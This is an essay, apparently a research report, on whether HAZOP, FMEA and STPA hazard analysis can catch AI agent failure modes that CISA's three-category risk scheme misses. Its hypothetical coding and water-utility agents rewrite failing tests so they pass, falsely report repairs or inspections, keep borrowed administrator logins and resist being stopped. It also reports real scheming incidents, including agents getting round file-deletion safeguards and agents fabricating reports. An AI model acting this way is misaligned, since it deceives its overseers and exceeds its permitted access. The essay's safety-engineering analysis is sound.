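# Can systematic hazard identification find the AI failure modes that risk taxonomies miss?

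## What a risk list does and what hazard identification does

Hazard identification is the stage of safety engineering in which people try to work out how a system could cause harm before it does. A hazard here is a state of a system that can lead to harm under unfavourable conditions, such as a tank above its safe pressure or software holding a password it does not need. Engineers in the chemical, aerospace and offshore oil industries have developed formal methods for identifying hazards since the middle of the twentieth century. Writers on AI risk often rely instead on risk taxonomies, which are fixed sets of categories for sorting known risks.

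Some official AI taxonomies have three categories: people misusing AI, people attacking AI systems, and faults in an AI system's design. A system that pursues an aim nobody gave it, hides this, or acquires unneeded access does not clearly fit any of these categories. Would a systematic method for identifying hazards find that danger if nobody told the analysts to look for it? The answer matters in practice because, as Mylius (2025) observed in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, the companies building the most capable models had all published safety frameworks, but none described in detail a structured approach to identifying hazards.

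### Sorting and generating

A taxonomy sorts risks that somebody has already thought of into categories. In hazard identification, analysts work from a description of a system to find hazards, including some that none of them had in mind at the start.

NOPSEMA's *Hazard identification* (2025), guidance from Australia's offshore petroleum safety authority, describes checklists as a final check that other studies have missed nothing. The authority warns operators against using a checklist as their only tool, because it may not cover every type of hazard and does not encourage lateral thinking. It wants the main technique to prompt ideas about hazards that operators have never experienced. Similarly, it treats a recorded accident as one example from a vast range of possible incidents, most of which may never happen.

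Even a carefully built taxonomy has this limit. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) classifies the ways in which AI agents (models that take actions through software tools, such as editing files or sending email) let down the people who delegate work to them. The team read Reddit posts until they had 120 that described a failure, and drafted categories from those. They then ran a language model over progressively larger samples of a 163,487-post collection to find failures that fitted none of the categories. This search added six categories, for a total of 23, and the team stopped when a pass found nothing new. That stopping rule is sensible, but it shows only that the list covers the failures users noticed and chose to post about. When the team surveyed 73 experienced users, the failures they rated most severe were also the ones they thought hardest to notice.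 A taxonomy built from reports probably has the weakest coverage of behaviour that a system conceals.

In practice the two activities overlap. An analyst can turn each category of a taxonomy into a prompt and ask, for example, how someone might attack or misuse each part of a system. NOPSEMA describes similar techniques, in which a team works through general words such as "fire" or "gas release". These prompts do help find hazards, but each one mostly leads to hazards within its own category, so the team tends to miss kinds of danger that the taxonomy leaves out.

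### Misaligned, deceptive and power-seeking behaviour

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to fix a bug in its online shop's checkout page. The agent can read and edit files, run the company's automated tests and connect to its servers.

Misaligned behaviour serves an aim other than the one developers or users intended, with no attacker directing it. For example, an agent is asked to fix a page where customers cannot pay. It fails to find the fault, so it rewrites the failing test to pass whatever the page does. All the tests now pass, but customers still cannot pay.

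Deceptive behaviour is misaligned behaviour in which the system misleads its overseers about its actions or goals. Here the agent reports that it repaired the page and confirmed the repair with a trial purchase, when it did neither.

Power-seeking behaviour means gaining or keeping access, resources or influence beyond what the task needs. It includes resisting correction. For example, an agent might come across an administrator's password in a configuration file, use it to create a permanent account for itself, and leave the account open when the task is done.

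The shop is invented, but behaviour like this occurs outside laboratories. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) analysed more than 183,420 transcripts that people had posted on X. They found 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026 of what they call scheming, by which they mean the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, or of related behaviour. In some cases coding agents got round safeguards against deleting files, and their users lost important work. None of the incidents was catastrophic. The count depends on what people chose to post, and it is often impossible to tell from one transcript whether a false report served some aim or was an ordinary mistake. Uncertainty about the motive matters less for a hazard analysis than for the count, because a shop whose checkout is wrongly reported as working loses the same sales either way.

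The larger worry is loss of control, when people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. A false report makes the system harder to correct, and an unneeded administrator account makes it harder to stop, though both problems are easy enough to fix in a single online shop.

### Why the three categories do not fit

The checkout case is neither misuse nor an attack. The company asked for an ordinary repair, and nobody planted instructions in the files or tampered with the model.

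Faulty design is harder to rule out. In the ordinary engineering sense, a faulty part is one that does not meet its specification. The file editor edited the file, the test program ran the tests it found, and the server accepted a valid password, so none of them was faulty in this sense. Whether the model was faulty is less clear. Some developers publish documents on how their models should behave, and an agent that lies about a repair departs from any reasonable version of them. But nobody can check a model's aims against such a document the way an inspector checks a valve against its drawing, and training may have rewarded the agent for making tests pass, which is exactly what it did. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that an AI might operate exactly as its developers trained it and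 still lead to hazards.

Engineers met this problem well before language models. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander. Its software had to shut off the descent engines when sensors in the legs signalled touchdown, but the sensors also produced false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected this noise, but the software requirements did not mention it, perhaps because the software was not supposed to be running at that stage. The programmers started it early to even out the load on the processor. The software registered the noise as a landing and shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface. No component had broken, and the software met its requirements.

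A defender of the three-category list can reply that flawed requirements and flawed training are design flaws too. "Faulty design" then covers everything that is neither misuse nor attack. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 experts wrote for policymakers, comes close to this approach. Its categories are malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and it lists loss of control under malfunctions, next to ordinary unreliability. According to Barrett and colleagues, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further and names deception and power-seeking behaviour among the possible sources of loss of control.

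So the reply is right that a broad enough category can hold these behaviours and that a taxonomy can name them outright. But both documents include these entries because their writers already had the danger in mind. An analyst trying to protect a checkout page, starting only from the words "faulty design", could list several pages of crashes and wrong prices before thinking of an agent that lies about its work.

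### Three methods for generating hazards

The hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, grew out of work in the 1960s at Imperial Chemical Industries, then a major British chemical company. *Trevor Kletz* (Flavell-While, 2012), a profile of the company's long-serving safety adviser, recounts how the production manager Ken Gee spent three days a week for four months examining the design of a new phenol plant and discovered many hazards that nobody would otherwise have foreseen. In a modern HAZOP, a team divides the system into nodes (its parts or steps) and combines an attribute of each, such as flow, with guide words such as "more" or "other than" to produce deviations from the design's intent.

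Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) goes back to United States military procedures of 1949 and spread through the space programme to car manufacturing. Analysts break a system into components, list each component's failure modes (the ways it can fail) and trace the effects of each failure upward through the system.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is the newest of the three. Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed it in the 2000s for complex systems that depend on software, and early applications included an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Analysts model who controls what and look for unsafe control actions, which are commands that lead to a hazard because they are missing, wrongly given, mistimed or last the wrong length of time. Analysts use it mainly to prevent accidents in which no part fails, like the Mars Polar Lander's.

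Each method starts from a different place, which affects whether analysts could find the checkout agent's behaviour. FMEA starts with a part that fails, so it fits poorly when every tool works. Qi, Conmy and colleagues (2022) write in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* that HAZOP assumes a problem can arise only from a deviation from the intended design. The result then depends heavily on how the team words the intent. Rewriting the test falls under the HAZOP guide word "other than" if the intent of the step is "repair the fault", but it isn't a deviation at all if the intent is "make the tests pass". STPA starts with control and feedback. A false report from the agent corrupts the feedback, but someone still has to think of the agent as a possible source of false reports. No method automatically removes the habit of assuming that systems and procedures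 only ever work as intended, which NOPSEMA calls "corporate blindness".

### Three senses of completeness

Engineers often describe these methods as systematic, which readers can easily take to mean complete. Completeness has at least three senses. Prompt coverage is the share of the method's prompts that the team used. Recall is the share of the system's hazards that the study found. Category coverage is the share of the system's hazard types for which the study found at least one example.

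In an invented HAZOP of the coding agent, the team uses five nodes, four attributes for each node and six guide words. That makes 5 × 4 × 6 = 120 prompts, and the team asks every one. The system in this example actually has 20 hazards, of four kinds.

| Kind of hazard | Real hazards | Found by the study |
|---|---|---|
| Software and tool faults | 8 | 7 |
| Attacks from outside | 5 | 4 |
| Misuse by staff | 4 | 3 |
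| Misaligned behaviour | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 14 |

Prompt coverage is 120 out of 120, or 100%. Recall is 14 out of 20, or 70%. Category coverage is three out of four, because the study found no hazards involving misaligned behaviour. Another team might find six, three, three and two hazards in the four rows. Its recall would also be 70%, but it would know that the agent could work against its instructions. Recall also counts every hazard equally, however bad its consequences, so the row where the study found nothing could contain the worst outcome in the table.

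Of the three figures, a real team can calculate only prompt coverage, because the minutes show which prompts it asked but it has no complete list of the real hazards. Teams may therefore be tempted to use prompt coverage as a substitute for the other two. *Comparing PHA Review Techniques* (2012), a conference paper on the meetings where process engineers run a HAZOP or similar study, uses investigations of industrial disasters to argue that these meetings do not recognise every hazard and that a "check the box" mentality persists nonetheless. Cameron, Mannan and colleagues (2017), in *Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition*, call hazard identification the weakest link in risk assessment and conclude that HAZOP and FMEA do not guarantee completeness.

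Measuring recall requires a substitute for the full set of hazards, which is unknown. The safety researcher Suokas proposed two, which *Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) sets out as formulas. His "coverage" is the number of hazards a method found divided by the number that anyone in the experiment found, counting only hazards that belong to the method's own search pattern. His "validity" is the share of hazards in accident reports that the method had found.

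If the invented HAZOP's search pattern does not include misaligned behaviour, the three hazards of that kind drop out of the denominator, and the score rises from 14 out of 20 to 14 out of 17, about 82%. A method can therefore do well on coverage in Suokas's sense while missing a whole category of hazard. Validity does not have that flaw, and when Suokas measured both for HAZOP, coverage was 89% and validity was 71%. But validity depends on accident reports, which contain only what came to light. Caseley and colleagues caution that accidents may not have revealed every hazard even by the time a system goes out of service. The shortfall would presumably be greater for behaviour that a system hides from its overseers.

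### The choice of cases

Eight cases bear on whether analysts using these methods would identify deceptive or power-seeking behaviour without being told to look for it. One is a taxonomy, the United States scheme for AI in critical infrastructure, which shows what a list of three categories can cover. Two concern guide words. The first is a HAZOP of a coding agent, and the second covers the new guide words that researchers have written for learned components, robots and attackers. In both, the question is whether guide words can lead analysts to such behaviour at all.

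Three cases measure how much the methods find: incidents at Finnish industrial plants, pairs of teams analysing the same system, and comparisons of STPA with older techniques. A fourth covers hazard analyses that people have carried out on language models and agents. The fifth traces how researchers first identified deceptive and power-seeking behaviour, and whether any hazard identification method played a part. The cases are not a random sample. Most of the measurements come from equipment that has no aims of its own, so the recall figures may not hold for AI agents.

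## The US three-category scheme for AI in critical infrastructure

In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which gave nine federal departments and agencies 90 days to assess the risks of AI in critical infrastructure. Critical infrastructure covers 16 sectors that the country depends on, including water, energy and food. To help with the assessments, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, issued a template and a guide in December 2023. Both contained a preliminary set of three risk categories.

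CISA used the same three preliminary categories to analyse the completed assessments, and in April 2024 the department used that analysis to write guidelines for the companies that own and run infrastructure. According to Industrial Cyber's *US DHS delivers safety and security guidelines to secure critical infrastructure*, the department wanted those companies to consider the three categories too. None of the reported steps required anyone to check whether a fourth category was missing.

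### The official definitions

The December 2023 wording appears in GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which examines federal programmes for Congress.

"Attacks using AI" means using AI "to automate, enhance, plan, or scale physical or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure". CISA's example is using AI to trick people into revealing sensitive information.

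"Attacks targeting AI systems" covers attacks on the AI that supports infrastructure, for instance by manipulating it into doing harm.

The category "Failures in AI design and implementation" covers "deficiencies or inadequacies" in how people plan, structure, implement or execute AI, when these cause "malfunctions or unintended behavior harmful to critical infrastructure".

The April 2024 guidelines kept most of this. SecurityWeek's *CISA rolls out new guidelines to mitigate AI risks* opens the third definition in nearly the same way. But Reed, in *Inside the DHS's AI security guidelines for critical infrastructure*, describes the result as malfunctions or other "unintended consequences", whereas the earlier text used "unintended behavior". He also lists autonomy, brittleness (breaking down in unfamiliar conditions) and inscrutability (giving outputs that people cannot explain) as common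 failures in this category.

Autonomy is an odd thing to call a failure, since companies buy AI agents to act without step-by-step instructions, and Reed does not define the word. It could mean that a company lets a system act alone where a person should approve each step, or that a system acts on an aim nobody gave it. The first meaning seems much more likely, because the agencies had reported that the most common uses of AI in their sectors were predictive and that companies mainly used AI for functions they had already partly automated. For a system that forecasts electricity demand, too much autonomy would usually mean that nobody checks the forecast.

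### Absent or buried

Suppose a water company asks an AI agent to schedule pump inspections and keep the backlog below ten. The company is short of crews, so the agent marks overdue inspections as complete, which is misaligned behaviour. It then tells the manager that crews carried them out, which is deceptive. It also keeps a login to the pump controls that an engineer lent it for a single job, which is power-seeking. No attacker is involved in any of these actions.

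CISA's wording supports the view that the third category already includes all this. Nobody intended the agent to forge records, so "unintended behavior" describes the forgery. Training that rewards a short backlog over an honest one is plausibly a deficiency in implementation. There is also a practical argument for such a wide category. A water company cannot inspect a model's training, and some precautions the agencies proposed, such as human monitoring of automated processes, would help against forged records whatever their cause.

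The opposing argument is that the definition requires an assessor to find a deficiency in the planning, structure, implementation or execution of the AI and work forward to the harm. This suits a forecasting model that misjudges a drought, because the assessor can find a deficiency, such as too few dry years in its data. The water company's case offers no such deficiency to start from, because the company bought a working model, followed the supplier's advice and set a sensible target.

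The other two categories make this gap harder to notice. Both cover skilful, deliberate harm directed by a hostile person, which leaves harm by mistake for the third. The inspection agent fits neither description well, because its steps are coordinated and it conceals them, but no hostile person directs it. The Department of Energy separated hostile acts from mistakes even more sharply. Its list, which Dark Reading's *Feds* describes, has "unintentional failure modes" alongside three kinds of hostile act: attacks against AI, hostile uses of AI and compromise of the AI supply chain.

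CISA's scheme covers misaligned behaviour only implicitly and gives almost no help in finding it. An official who already had the forged records could classify them under design and implementation, but would probably never think of them by starting from that category. This gap mattered less in 2023 than it does now, because a model that only forecasts demand has no inspection records to forge.

### What the audit measured

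GAO compared all 17 assessments, which covered the 16 sectors and one subsector, with six activities it selected from federal guidance on risk assessment.

| Activity | Assessments that did it fully | The rest |
|---|---|---|
| Documenting the method | 15 | 2 in part |
| Identifying uses of AI | 17 | None |
| Identifying potential risks | 0 | 16 in part, 1 not at all |
| Evaluating the level of risk | 0 | 17 in part or not at all |
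| Identifying mitigations | 16 | 1 not at all |
| Matching mitigations to risks | 0 | 7 in part, 10 not at all |

GAO's audit tested the agencies' method and did not look for missing categories of risk, so the 16 partial results for identifying risks do not show that the agencies overlooked whole kinds of danger. GAO expected each assessment to cover threats, vulnerabilities, impact and likelihood, and assessors usually fell short by giving no likelihood. An assessment that never mentioned misaligned behaviour could have passed on all six activities. Of the three senses of completeness, the audit comes closest to measuring prompt coverage, because GAO checked whether assessors had completed each step.

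GAO's vocabulary also suits attackers better than misbehaving agents. GAO defines likelihood as the probability that a threat can exploit a vulnerability, so it is unclear what an assessor should enter as the "threat" when the company's own scheduling software is forging records. A security specialist might call the software an insider threat, but that means treating it as a possible culprit, which CISA's categories do not encourage.

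It is unclear whether any assessor thought of such a case. GAO did not link its findings to particular sectors, because the material was potentially sensitive, and it described only a few entries. In one of them, an assessor proposed kill switches to shut down an AI system if someone compromised it. That assessor had therefore considered having to stop an AI system, but in GAO's summary the reason was an attack.

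### How a template steers its users

Although GAO collected the evidence for another purpose, its audit gives some support to the idea that assessors address what a template covers and little else. CISA's 2023 template had sections for method, uses of AI, risks and mitigations. It had no place for likelihood, the level of risk or matching mitigations to risks. At least 15 of the 17 assessments were complete on method, uses and mitigations. None fully evaluated the level of risk or matched mitigations to risks, and only one gave a likelihood. Most agencies told GAO they had followed the template.

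The template may not fully explain why agencies left out likelihood. They complained about the 90-day deadline, and likelihood is hard to estimate for a technology with little history. GAO also suggests that agencies struggled to match mitigations to risks partly because they had not determined the level of risk. Still, likelihood is a routine part of risk assessment, and agencies left it out when the template did not mention it. They were much less likely to include, unprompted, a hazard that most of them had probably never encountered.

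An assessor at the water company who takes the three categories one at a time might produce something like this:

| Category | Question it suggests | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks using AI | Who might use AI against us? | Criminals sending convincing fake emails to control-room staff |
| Attacks targeting AI systems | How could someone manipulate our inspection agent? | Hidden instructions in a contractor's work order |
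| Failures in AI design and implementation | What could we or the supplier have got wrong? | Bad pump data, crashes, impractical schedules |

These hazards are real, and the company should know about them. But none of the questions prompts the assessor to consider what the agent would do if forging a record were the easiest way to meet its target, how the manager would notice a false report, which logins the agent has kept from earlier jobs, or whether it might interfere with an engineer trying to switch it off. A water engineer could start answering most of these missing questions without knowing anything about machine learning, so lack of expertise is not the main obstacle.

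### Two schemes that name loss of control

Developers can follow the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI to meet their legal obligations. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, published by the European Commission, lists four risks that every signatory must identify and analyse. Three concern weapons of mass destruction, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The fourth is loss of control, defined as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Possible origins of loss of control include misalignment, deception, power-seeking and resistance to goal modification.

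Signatories must also look for risks beyond these four. They start from five broad types of risk, such as risks to public health or to fundamental rights, and consider possible sources. The chapter lists 37 sources: 14 model capabilities, 10 propensities and 13 features of a model's release or surroundings. Misalignment with human intent is one of the propensities, and power-seeking is part of another. A developer who paired every type of risk with every source would have 5 × 37 = 185 prompts, and the exercise would begin to resemble a HAZOP. The code does not require this, however, and a developer could satisfy a loose reading of it with a much less thorough search.

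The *International AI Safety Report 2026* resembles CISA's scheme more closely, listing loss of control under malfunctions. On this point, the two schemes differ only by that subheading, which CISA could have added without changing its categories.

A subheading helps only if assessors recognise that it covers their systems, and the Safety Report's definition may be too demanding for that. As *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) quotes it, AI systems must be operating "outside of anyone's control", and regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible. That paper favours the definition because it limits emergency planning to catastrophic cases. But an engineer at the water company could cancel the agent's login in a minute, so an assessor might reasonably decide that the entry doesn't apply. The EU wording works better at this scale, because a manager who relies on forged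 records can no longer direct the inspections reliably.

People can also lose control of AI without any misaligned behaviour. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) distinguishes AI systems that actively undermine control from people who passively cede it. Infrastructure companies could cede control by handing over one function after another, and the sector agencies expected AI to take on more complex functions.

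The comparison is a little unfair to CISA because the EU chapter has a different audience. Its drafters expected it to apply to between 5 and 15 developers of the most advanced models, who can test a model's tendencies before release. A water company usually can't do that testing, but it does decide which systems an agent can enter and who checks the agent's reports, so it needs the prompt too.

### The scheme since 2025

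CISA revised the template in August 2024, before the audit came out. It kept the three categories, asked assessors for more specific threats and consequences, and had them match mitigations to particular uses of AI. GAO found that the new version still left out likelihood and the level of risk, and recommended another revision. The department agreed and expected to issue more guidance by 31 March 2025.

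President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, which removed the requirement for the annual assessments. In March he ordered a review of federal preparedness and infrastructure policy, and the department paused work on a related security memorandum. In February 2026 GAO still listed its recommendation as open, with completion now due on 31 March 2027. Completing it will fix only the faults that GAO measured, which did not include a missing category.

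Separate guidance has filled much of the gap. On 1 May 2026 CISA (2026) announced guidance on AI agents that it wrote with the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), the resulting document, describes five groups of risk: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure and accountability.

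The agencies now give behaviour its own heading, separate from design. Under it they describe goal misalignment, such as an agent that turns off security updates because reboots would reduce its uptime score, and deceptive behaviour, including agents that misrepresent their actions to avoid shutdown. When CISA wrote specifically about agents, it did not leave these behaviours under design failures, which is fairly strong evidence about the 2023 scheme.

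Some of the earlier emphasis on attackers remains. In the scenario that introduces the behaviour group, a malicious insider gets an update agent to delete firewall logs. The agencies do not name power-seeking. They warn that an agent may end up with more access than it needs, but they attribute this to misconfiguration, overly broad permissions and inherited roles, all of which are human mistakes. Several of the precautions they recommend would still work against power-seeking, such as prohibiting agents from modifying their own privileges.

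The agencies also recommend STPA because, they say, risks in agent systems often come from interactions between parts. CISA's advice now includes a method for identifying hazards as well as a longer list of them. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported in August that the White House has announced a framework for evaluating the most capable AI but is not releasing it publicly, so it is harder to judge what the framework would add.

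The new behaviour heading was soon in use. On 10 August 2026 ABC News reported that an AI assistant had altered an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period, and removed another customer from a waiting list. A day later the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) classed the incident as goal misalignment. The classification was quick and sensible, but it came after the event, and nothing suggests that the gym or the makers of its booking system had foreseen the problem.

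A more serious incident that summer is harder to place in the 2023 scheme. AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. For Hugging Face, this was an attack using AI, but that category would lead an assessor to look for a hostile person behind the agents. For OpenAI, it was a failure of implementation. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly established, gives neglect of basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson. An assessor using CISA's template could enter that lesson and stop there, without recording the panel's graver concern that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do.

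## A guide-word study (HAZOP) of a coding agent, worked through

In principle, a team should identify misaligned behaviour more readily with a HAZOP than with CISA's three categories, because a HAZOP starts from what the system is supposed to do. Whether the team does so depends largely on choices it makes before asking its first question, which a worked example makes easier to see.

### The procedure

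The standard guide to the method is IEC 61882, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. According to BSI's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2001), the British edition of that standard, a team generally needs at least four people and rarely more than seven. The leader should not be closely associated with the design, but the team always needs the viewpoints of the designer and the user. It should meet just before the design is frozen, when there is enough detail to answer its questions. For each node, the team then goes through the same steps:

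1. The designer explains the design intent, which BSI defines as the designer's "desired, or specified range of behaviour".
2. The team lists the node's attributes, such as flow, temperature and pressure for a pipe.
3. It applies a guide word to an attribute to produce a deviation, and drops combinations that make no sense.
4. It works backwards to possible causes of the deviation.
5. It works forwards to the consequences.
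6. It notes existing safeguards that would prevent or reveal the deviation. A safeguard is not a reason to leave the hazard out of the record.
7. It agrees actions and names a person to follow up each one.

The team repeats steps 3 to 7 until it has used every guide word on every attribute, then moves to the next node. It can record every combination or only those that revealed a problem. BSI prefers the full record for audits, because a list of problems alone does not show how thoroughly the team searched.

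Attributes are called "elements" and "characteristics" in the 2001 edition and "properties" in the 2016 edition, while process engineers usually call them parameters. Primatech's *Comparison of HAZOP Application Guide* concludes that the new terms should not change how those engineers run a study.

BSI lists seven basic guide words and four more for time and sequence. It also gives examples of how teams might read them in a chemical plant and in programmable electronics, meaning control systems that run on software:

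| Guide word | Meaning | In a chemical plant | In programmable electronics |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | None of the intent happens | No flow | No data or signal passes |
| More | Quantitative increase | Higher temperature | Data pass too fast |
| Less | Quantitative decrease | Lower temperature | Data pass too slowly |
| As well as | The intent happens, plus something extra | Impurities | An extra or spurious signal |
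| Part of | Only some of the intent happens | Part of a fluid transfer | Incomplete data |
| Reverse | The logical opposite of the intent | Backward flow | Normally not relevant |
| Other than | Something else happens instead | Transfer of the wrong material | Incorrect data |
| Early, late | Wrong clock time | Cooling starts too soon or too late | Signals arrive too soon or too late |
| Before, after | Wrong place in a sequence | Mixing comes too soon or too late in the sequence | Signals arrive out of order |

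A team may add guide words if it agrees on them before the study starts, and researchers have written new sets for learned components, robots and attackers.

Some official guides describe this procedure as exhaustive. The New South Wales Department of Planning's *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011) state that the guide words will lead a team to explore "every conceivable way" in which operation could depart from the intent. ASEMS Online's *HAZOP*, a guide from the UK Ministry of Defence, claims "complete coverage of all possible problems". BSI says the search is comprehensive only if the attributes cover all relevant aspects of the design intent and the guide words cover all deviations. Engineers have had decades to learn which attributes matter for a pipe, but nobody has that experience with coding agents.

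### "More flow" in a refinery

The New South Wales Department of Planning illustrates the method with a fictional refinery that recovers kerosene from used cleaning solvent. One node is the pipe that feeds solvent into a distillation column, where heat separates the kerosene from the residue. For this pipe, "more" and "flow" give the following row:

| Deviation | Cause | Consequence | Safeguard | Action |
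|---|---|---|---|---|
| More flow | Fault in the flow controller | Liquid rises in the column and its temperature falls. The heater reaches its limit, a connecting pipe floods and the column stops working. | None | Fit an independent high-flow alarm. The instrument engineer is responsible. |

The guide word only prompts the team to consider too much liquid at this pipe. The rest of the analysis comes from the engineers' own knowledge. The last column specifies an "independent" alarm because one that relied on the faulty controller might fail along with it.

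"Reverse flow" produces a less obvious hazard in the same refinery. When the column cools after a shutdown, it can suck in air through a vent, and the air can form an explosive mixture with kerosene vapour at the next start. An engineer thinking only about normal running could easily miss that. The fictional team recommends considering a nitrogen purge to keep the air out.

### Four attributes of a coding agent

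This study is invented for illustration. It examines a coding agent that an online shop has asked to repair its checkout page. The agent takes a task, uses software tools with permissions the shop has granted, reports to a human reviewer and accepts correction. To keep the study short, the team treats all this as one node. The design intent is that the agent repairs the payment fault in the ticket, uses only the access the repair needs, tells the reviewer accurately what it did, and stops when told to.

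The team picks four attributes: the aim pursued, the permissions used, the content of the report and the response to a stop order. Applying the seven basic guide words to each gives 28 prompts. Many of the results are mundane. For example, "no" applied to permissions gives an agent that cannot open the files, and "less" applied to the report gives one too short to be useful. The table below shows more interesting results, and its last column gives an innocent cause that the team might reasonably suggest for each.

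| Attribute | Guide word | Deviation | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim pursued | As well as | The agent repairs the page and also pursues a second aim | An instruction left over from an earlier task |
| Aim pursued | Other than | It makes the tests pass instead of repairing the page | The ticket mentioned only the failing test |
| Permissions used | More | It uses an administrator's password that the repair does not need | Nobody told it where its access ended |
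| Permissions used | Reverse | It takes access away from an engineer | A mistaken edit to a settings file |
| Content of report | Part of | It does not mention that it rewrote a test | A limit on the report's length |
| Content of report | Other than | It describes a repair and a trial purchase that never happened | It misread a log |
| Response to a stop order | No | It carries on working | The order never arrived |
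| Response to a stop order | Reverse | It acts to prevent the stop | None that comes easily to mind |

The table contains all three kinds of behaviour. The second aim is misaligned, the false report may be deceptive, and the unneeded password and the resistance to stopping may be power-seeking. A team could have produced every cell with the guide-word list from 2001.

The team then completes the row for each deviation, as it would for a pipe. For the false report, the possible causes are that the agent misread the test results, that it guessed when it ran out of time, or that its training rewarded reports of success more than accurate ones. The consequence is that the reviewer closes the ticket while the shop keeps losing sales. The existing safeguard is the automated test program, but the agent can edit the tests, so it is no more independent than an alarm wired through the faulty flow controller.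 The team recommends keeping the tests where the agent cannot change them and having a person make a trial purchase before anyone closes a ticket. Both measures take little effort, and neither requires knowledge of how the model works inside.

This does not prove that HAZOP finds misaligned behaviour, because the four attributes correspond closely to what people already worry about in AI agents. Whoever chose them had done much of the hazard identification before applying the first guide word. A fairer test would use attributes chosen by a team without those worries.

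### The same agent with value, rate and timing

Engineers who study ordinary control software tend to look at signals. *Assessing Cyber Risks in Hydropower Systems Through HAZOP and Bow-Tie Analysis* (2026) examines the system that controls a dam's spillway gates, and describes guide words as a way to express deviations in sensor readings, control signals and machinery responses. This focus makes sense because a gate can harm people by opening too far, too fast or at the wrong moment.

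Suppose a second team carries this habit over to the coding agent and uses the attributes value, rate and timing. It might get these results:

| Guide word | First team | Second team |
|---|---|---|
| More | The agent uses access the repair does not need | The agent sends edits faster than the server can accept them |
| As well as | The agent pursues a second aim | A duplicate edit command reaches the server |
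| Other than | The agent describes a repair that never happened | The report contains a wrong ticket number |
| Reverse | The agent acts to prevent a stop | Left out as not relevant |

The second aim and the excess access no longer appear at all. An edit that the agent makes with a borrowed administrator's password can have a correct value and normal rate and timing. The false report is partly captured, since "fixed" is the wrong value for a page that is still broken. A sharp engineer might then consider that the agent could give false accounts of its work. But "incorrect data" more naturally suggests corrupted files and mismatched versions, and the team would probably consider only those.

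In its examples for programmable electronics, BSI marks the guide word "reverse" as normally not relevant, which is reasonable for data that flow in one direction. But a team that followed this example for a coding agent would drop "reverse" before the meeting began, and it is the guide word most likely to prompt them to consider whether the agent might resist correction.

Both teams can reach 100% prompt coverage by putting all their prompts to the group. The difference in what they found comes entirely from their choice of attributes. The standard, IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), leaves that choice to judgement, calling it "to some extent a subjective decision". Guiochet (2016), in *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML*, considers the choice highly important because the whole study relies on it, and Qi and colleagues write that defining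 attributes depends on expert knowledge. A superseded British defence standard, DEFSTAN's *HAZOP Studies on Systems Containing Programmable Electronics* (2000), has separate clauses on attributes and on interpreting each combination of attribute and guide word.

BSI warns that a HAZOP considers only the parts that appear in the team's description of the system. For programmable electronics, BSI suggests diagrams of data flow, timing, logic and state changes. None of these diagrams has an obvious place for an agent's aim, and a password stored in a configuration file will probably not appear on any of them.

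HAZOP can reveal some misaligned behaviour that a team did not already suspect. People have long used the method on more than pipes and signals. BSI mentions operating sequences and administrative procedures, and IEC adds that a part can be a clause in a contract. A team that described the agent as a worker following a procedure would naturally ask what the worker is allowed to touch, what it reports and who can call it off. Those questions lead to three of the four attributes without any theory of deceptive AI. The fourth is the agent's aim, which few people would list as a property of software unless they already thought the software might pursue something other than its task.

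So whether a study describes the agent as a flow of data or as someone doing a job may matter more than which guide words it uses. Both are ordinary descriptions, and a study can easily include both.

### A false report that looks like a bug

Even with good attributes, a team can find a deviation and miss the category of failure. The innocent causes in the table are all plausible, and software engineers have seen most of them before, so a team that reaches the false report may write "misread log", ask a programmer to look into it and go on to the next cell. Rushton, Gowers and colleagues surveyed how ten offshore companies used HAZOP. They warn in *Hazard and Operability Study of Offshore Installations* that even a team that has identified the right deviation may not recognise a cause or consequence.

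Defenders can answer that the motive hardly matters, because a trial purchase reveals the broken page whatever caused it. That seems right for safeguards of this kind.

It works less well for actions aimed at the cause. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) tested 11 language-model agents on five types of task under realistic constraints. When reporting to users, agents guessed or simulated results, concealed problems and in some cases fabricated documents. Adding a countermeasure to the agents' instructions reduced this only to a limited extent, and strict output format requirements made it considerably more frequent. A shop that blamed sloppy formatting for false reports and imposed a stricter format could end up with more false reports.

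The same results show why teams will keep disagreeing about the category. An agent that fills a mandatory field with a guess may have no aim beyond filling the field. It would help if the study leader recorded both an ordinary mistake and a misaligned aim as possible causes. BSI already expects the team to look for more than one cause.

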